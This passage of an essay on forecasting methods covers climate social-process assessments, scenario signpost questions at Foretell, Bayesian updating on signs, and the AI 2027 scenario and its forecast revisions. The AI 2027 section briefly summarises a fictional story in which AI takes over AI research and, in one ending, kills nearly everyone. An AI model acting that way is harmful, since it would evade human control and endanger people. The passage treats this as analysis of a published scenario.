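For the 2023 edition, Engels and colleagues studied ten social processes, including United Nations negotiations, new laws, protests, lawsuits, company behaviour and consumption. For each process, they asked what conditions would allow it to drive deep cuts in emissions and whether those conditions existed. They concluded that the world was not plausibly on course to eliminate net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and that companies and consumers in particular were holding back progress. They therefore judged limiting warming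 to 1.5 °C implausible too. In the 2024 edition, they examined what would help or prevent adaptation in particular places.

This method includes politics, which Mercure and colleagues left out of their forecasts. Readers can also see which evidence supports the conclusion and challenge it process by process. The method requires researchers who know each process well, and they have to agree on how to weigh, for example, a successful lawsuit against rising consumption. The result is a verdict in words, so readers can't tell whether "not plausible" means a 1% or a 10% chance. The "non-negligible likelihood" that the new climate scenarios require is unclear in the same way.

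### Forecast questions drawn from scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock propose using short-range forecasts to tell which scenario the world is moving towards. They accept that forecasters do little better than guessing when they predict political events three to five years ahead, but forecasters can answer precise questions about the next year or two. The answers to a group of such questions may indicate which longer path is unfolding.

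They illustrate this with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Signs of a triumphant China would include control of a disputed island by the end of 2020 and economic growth above 10% in 2023. If forecasters raised their probabilities for several such events at once, the US government would have an early warning.

But some signs carry little information. Suppose the triumphant scenario starts with a probability of 25%, and growth above 10% in 2023 has a 5% chance in that scenario and a 1% chance in the others. Growth was actually about 5%, which should lower the probability of the triumphant scenario only from 25% to 24%, because growth of 10% or less was very likely in every scenario.

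The most useful questions have answers that differ strongly between scenarios. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views, and estimated how informative each one was.

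In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried a version of Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal at Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University. They wrote three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether tensions between the United States and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed. They then chose measurable signs of each, such as trade between the two countries, and asked a crowd of forecasters to predict them.

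The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion less than the $647 billion projected by extending the past trend. To compare different measures, Page and colleagues divided each gap between the crowd's forecast and the trend by the width of the trend's 95% range. For trade, this was 142 ÷ 156, or 0.9. The average across trade, visas, public opinion and military flights was 0.6 in the direction of greater tension, which made the two scenarios with rising tension look most likely.

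That conclusion was right, since tensions did rise and the AI industry boomed. But trade in 2021 was about $655 billion, very close to the trend and far above the crowd's forecast, so trade was a poor sign of tension. This one miss doesn't show that such crowds are generally inaccurate. CSET, the centre that ran Foretell, reported in March 2021 that its crowd had outperformed trends in early results.

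Averaging the signs also leaves out an estimate of how likely each sign is under each scenario, which is needed to turn the signs into a probability for each scenario. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, and a sign has a 60% chance of appearing under the first and a 40% chance under the second. If the sign appears, the first scenario's probability rises to 60%. Five independent signs of this kind would raise it to 88%, but five signs with the same cause might barely raise it above 60%. Forecasts of whether the signs will appear can be scored, but checking the 60% and 40% estimates would require many similar cases whose outcomes are known, and there won't be any for scenarios of 2050.

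*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests testing how well people predict other forecasters' judgments on long-run questions. This gives quick feedback, but it rewards agreement with the group even if the group is wrong.

The method also needs an organisation that will keep asking and updating questions for decades. Foretell moved from Georgetown to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which has closed it after scoring 298 questions. Researchers at RAND and the forecasting company Metaculus have published *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a similar method in which planners revise their scenarios when an answer surprises them.

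### A story and its probabilities in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, keeps a detailed story separate from its probability forecasts. The story follows an imaginary company month by month as AI takes over AI research. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, a small group of people stays in control. The team also published probability distributions for when AI would reach particular abilities, with median dates generally later than those in the story.

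Many readers nevertheless took the year in the title as the forecast. When the team moved its median dates to later years in late 2025, some news reports described this as a delay to the destruction of humanity. Technical critics focused more on the probabilities and objected to how the underlying model extrapolated recent progress.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

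Because the forecasts were separate, the team could change them twice without rewriting the story. The new dates are close to those in the story, which may make the rest of it seem more likely. But the forecasts give probabilities for when AI will gain a given ability. They don't cover how companies and governments would respond, which determines how the story ends.
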